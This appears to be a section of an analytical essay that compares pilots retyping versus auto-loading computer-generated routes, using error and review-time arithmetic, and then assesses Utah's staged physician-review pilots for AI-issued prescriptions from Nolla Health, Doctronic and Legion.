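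The table uses two pairs of detection rates. The first comes from the routing errors in Hahn and Hansman's experiment at MIT. The second is an assumption that favors typing, in line with the National Research Council panel's view.

| Per 10,000 routes | Typing, MIT rate | Loading, MIT rate | Typing, assumed rate | Loading, assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 42% | 64% | 80% | 50% |
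| Unsuitable routes that take effect | 29 | 18 | 10 | 25 |
| Transfer errors that take effect | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful executions | 49 | 28 | 30 | 35 |

With the MIT rates, loading does better on both kinds of error, so it would be the better method no matter how many of the routes were unsuitable. With the assumed rates, typing stops 15 more unsuitable routes but lets through 10 more transfer errors, so five fewer errors get through overall.

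### The break-even point

In the second case, the better method depends on how often the computer's plans are unsuitable. Typing leaves transfer errors in 0.2 percent of routes and loading in 0.1 percent, while typing catches 30 percentage points more of the unsuitable routes. The two methods do equal harm when

*p* = (0.2% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 50%) ≈ 0.33%

or about 33 unsuitable routes in 10,000. Typing is better above that level and loading below it.

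The result depends on how many typing errors pilots catch. If they caught 70 percent instead of 80, typing would lead to 40 harmful executions, compared with 35 for loading. If they caught 90 percent, typing would leave no more transfer errors than loading and would be the better method at any value of *p*. Pilots probably catch typing errors more easily than unsuitable plans, since Olson writes that researchers generally consider a wrong entry easier to detect than a wrong plan. But nobody has measured *c* for routes well enough to choose between 70 and 90 percent.

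With the assumed transfer errors and 50 unsuitable routes in 10,000, typing would have to raise the detection rate by 20 points to be worthwhile. The 95 percent confidence interval for the MIT results extends only to about 5 points in typing's favor, although it doesn't account for the problems with the experiment that made typing look worse. With 10 unsuitable routes in 10,000, typing would have to catch all of them while loading caught none. So if a computer's plans are very good, retyping them cannot catch more errors than it adds unless people make fewer typing errors, or notice more of them, than the example assumes.

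Routes into storms are a special case because the MIT pilots caught 96 percent of them. If all 50 unsuitable routes led into storms and pilots caught 96 percent with either method, only two would get through. Transfer errors would then cause most of the harmful executions, which would total 22 with typing and 12 with loading.

### Routes and altitudes may need different answers

Some evidence supports the assumption that loading lowers error detection. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded data link clearances into the flight management system and the autopilot panel. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice when a clearance to descend gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some intervened late or in the wrong way, for instance by troubleshooting an autopilot they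 presumed was faulty.

*Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992), the published version of the MIT work, suggests that loading may still be the better method. The two findings may be compatible. Olson cites research suggesting that automation can improve pilots' knowledge of the general route relative to waypoints and hazards, because they no longer have to concentrate on the details of controlling the system. Their knowledge of those details can worsen at the same time.

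A pilot who loads a clearance might therefore be more likely to notice that it leads to the wrong airport, and less likely to notice that an altitude makes no sense. If so, a single detection rate for all clearances is misleading. Designers would need to do the count separately for routes and altitudes, and might decide to load routes but have the pilot set altitudes. Rehmann recommended the same division, though out of concern about which pilot is flying.

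### The price of attention

Suppose a pilot spends 10 seconds reviewing each route before he loads it. Reviewing 10,000 routes then takes about 28 hours. If 0.5 percent are unsuitable and he catches 64 percent of those, he catches 32, which is about 52 minutes of review for each one caught. If *p* is the fraction of plans that are unsuitable and *d* is the fraction of those caught, the time per unsuitable plan caught is the time per review divided by *pd*.

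The better the computer's plans are, the more review time it takes to catch each bad one. If one route in 1,000 were unsuitable, the same review would take about 4 hours and 20 minutes per catch. That may still be worthwhile, depending on what the catch prevents. An hour of a pilot's attention is little to spend on keeping an airliner out of a severe thunderstorm, but a lot to spend on avoiding a few minutes of headwind.

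The average time a review takes is also a poor guide to whether typing is worth the extra time. Suppose typing takes 20 seconds longer than loading. In the case that favors typing, typing 10,000 routes takes about 56 extra hours and results in five fewer harmful executions, or about 11 hours for each one avoided. With the MIT rates, the same 56 hours would result in 21 more harmful executions.

The burden of a review also depends on when it happens. Olson reports that cockpit automation has tended to shift pilots' workload rather than reduce it. It removes work in cruise, when pilots have little to do, and adds work during departures and arrivals, when frequent changes of route and altitude require a lot of data entry. Researchers call this clumsy automation. A ten-second review that may displace nothing in cruise has to take time from another task during an arrival.

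Under high workload, people also tend to concentrate on a few conspicuous things and ignore the rest. Olson mentions this as a possible reason why an Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed in the Everglades in 1972. The crew were preoccupied with a burned-out landing gear indicator and didn't notice that the aircraft was gradually descending. A prompt that requires an answer at a bad moment could have a similar effect, and a count of bad plans approved would not include the resulting error.

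### Good plans refused

A careful reviewer will also refuse some good plans by mistake. If he refuses 1 percent of them, then out of 10,000 routes he will refuse about 100 good ones and catch 32 unsuitable ones. About three of every four refusals will be mistaken, even though he judges 99 percent of the good routes correctly, because good routes far outnumber unsuitable ones.

If each mistaken refusal takes the pilot and controller five minutes to sort out, the total time spent per unsuitable route caught rises from 52 to about 68 minutes. A refusal that leaves a traffic conflict unresolved can do much more harm than a five-minute delay.

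### What pilots said they wanted

Olson and Sarter also surveyed 206 airline pilots. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent to both management by exception and full automation, and they most often gave control as the main reason. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical.

The count gives a way to test these preferences. If a pilot checks plans equally carefully under both arrangements, the choice affects only the plans he doesn't get to in time, which wait under consent and otherwise take effect. With 0.5 percent of plans unsuitable, consent delays 199 good plans for every unsuitable one it holds back. Ignoring the effort of answering, consent is therefore better if letting one unsuitable plan take effect does more harm than delaying 199 good ones.

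The pilots' shift for less critical tasks makes sense on this test, because an unsuitable plan does less harm when little is at stake. Time pressure can also justify a shift if waiting is harmful. For example, a late instruction to turn away from traffic may be as dangerous as a wrong one.

High workload is a weaker reason to shift to management by exception. A busy pilot leaves more plans waiting, but the ratio of good to unsuitable plans among them stays at 199 to 1, so the harm that consent prevents and the delay it causes grow in the same proportion. The effort of answering each prompt can justify the shift, since management by exception lets him ignore a plan when he has something more urgent to do. But unsuitable plans then take effect unseen when he is least able to deal with them. A hurried approval may not be much better, because time pressure made the pilots in Olson and Sarter's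 experiment miss more conflicts.

Management by exception also depends on the pilot being able to stop the automation. In the survey, 78 percent of the pilots said automation had surprised them, and many said overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. Olson cites a study of pilots who flew aircraft with computerized displays, in which more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation came from difficulty reprogramming it, not from difficulty taking manual control. A pilot who vetoes a route may still have to tell the computer what to do instead.

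The count leaves out control, the reason pilots gave most often, which may be a flaw in the count rather than a mistake by the pilots. The captain is legally responsible for the flight, and Olson reports that systems in many fields work poorly when operators have responsibility without the authority to act on it. However, the survey measured pilots' preferences, not how well they performed under each arrangement.

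### Reviewing only some of the plans

If approving every plan takes too much time, an organization can require approval only for the plans most likely to be unsuitable. Suppose software picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 routes, such as those near forecast storms, and these include 40 of the 50 unsuitable ones. Pilots review only those 1,000, again for 10 seconds each, and catch 64 percent of the 40, or about 26. The time per catch falls from 52 minutes to between six and seven minutes.

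Reviewing the other 9,000 routes would take another 25 hours and catch about six of the 10 unsuitable ones among them. Each catch would take nearly four hours. An organization deciding whether to review these routes should therefore compare the harm from an unsuitable route with four hours of a pilot's time, not with the average of 52 minutes per catch for reviewing everything.

This example assumes that pilots check the selected routes no more carefully than the others. They might check them more carefully, since one in 25 of the selected routes is unsuitable rather than one in 200. But in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people did not become stricter when a model screened out harmless requests for them.

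### Utah's staged test of AI prescribing

When a system is new, nobody knows how often its plans are unsuitable. Requiring approval for every plan then has a second benefit, because the reviewers' decisions help measure *p*. The need for this measurement declines as evidence builds up, which is a reason to start with strict approval and relax it later.

Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state has approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. It does not prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

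For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which extends to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every one afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample.

Published accounts differ on how physicians review the prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each prescription at first. In this account, reviews then take place at least weekly, and later cover 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated.

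Moving from the first stage to the second removes the overt act, so a physician can correct a bad prescription only after it takes effect. This is easier to justify for acne cream than for most medicines, because a patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it when the physician notices the mistake.

In the third stage, review mainly measures the system's error rate. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are unsuitable. A random 10 percent sample would miss all five in about 59 percent of months. Even if the number doubled to ten, the sample would miss all of them in about 35 percent of months. Reviewing every case with a side effect should help, but only with errors that cause a noticeable side effect.

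### When there is enough evidence to relax

ABC News reports that Nolla Health's system must meet safety targets before each new stage, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The state must also approve each new stage in writing.

One hundred patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If one prescription in 200 caused a serious adverse event, the chance of seeing none would be about 61 percent among 100 patients and about 8 percent among 500. The first stage is also a poor test of how the AI will perform alone, because physicians stop the prescriptions they think are wrong. Any adverse events in that stage would come from prescriptions that both the AI and the physicians got wrong.

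The agreement target has a different weakness. Physicians who approve prescriptions without reading them raise the agreement rate, which makes it easier for the system to move to a stage with less review. Nolla Health already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. The figure would be more convincing if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, or if the company had planted some bad prescriptions to see whether the clinicians noticed.

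Disagreement can also overstate the danger. A physician may refuse a prescription that would have done no harm, so the share refused is not the same as *p*. In another Utah test, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to a status update from about three months after launch, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

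At that time, a clinician still had to authorize every renewal. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. Officials therefore have to decide whether to relax the approval requirement before they know much about the benefits of doing so.

The targets for a third company, Legion, are stricter. Its system passes a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidality, mania or other warning signs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must review the first 250 requests in advance and agree with more than 98 percent of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a target above 99 percent, and then move to monthly random samples. A larger trial and higher targets make sense where a mistake could do more harm, though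 physicians could still agree carelessly.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of staged design in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is strongest where the error rate can change unnoticed, for example because the company updates its model or begins to treat different patients. Results from the first few hundred patients would then be a poor guide to later ones, and a small sample could take months to reveal the change.

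Utah does plan for this possibility. In its form *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies that want to run such tests how they will return to an earlier stage if performance gets worse or patients are harmed. The state's agreement with Nolla Health also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output, so Nolla has a financial reason not to drop physician approval too early.
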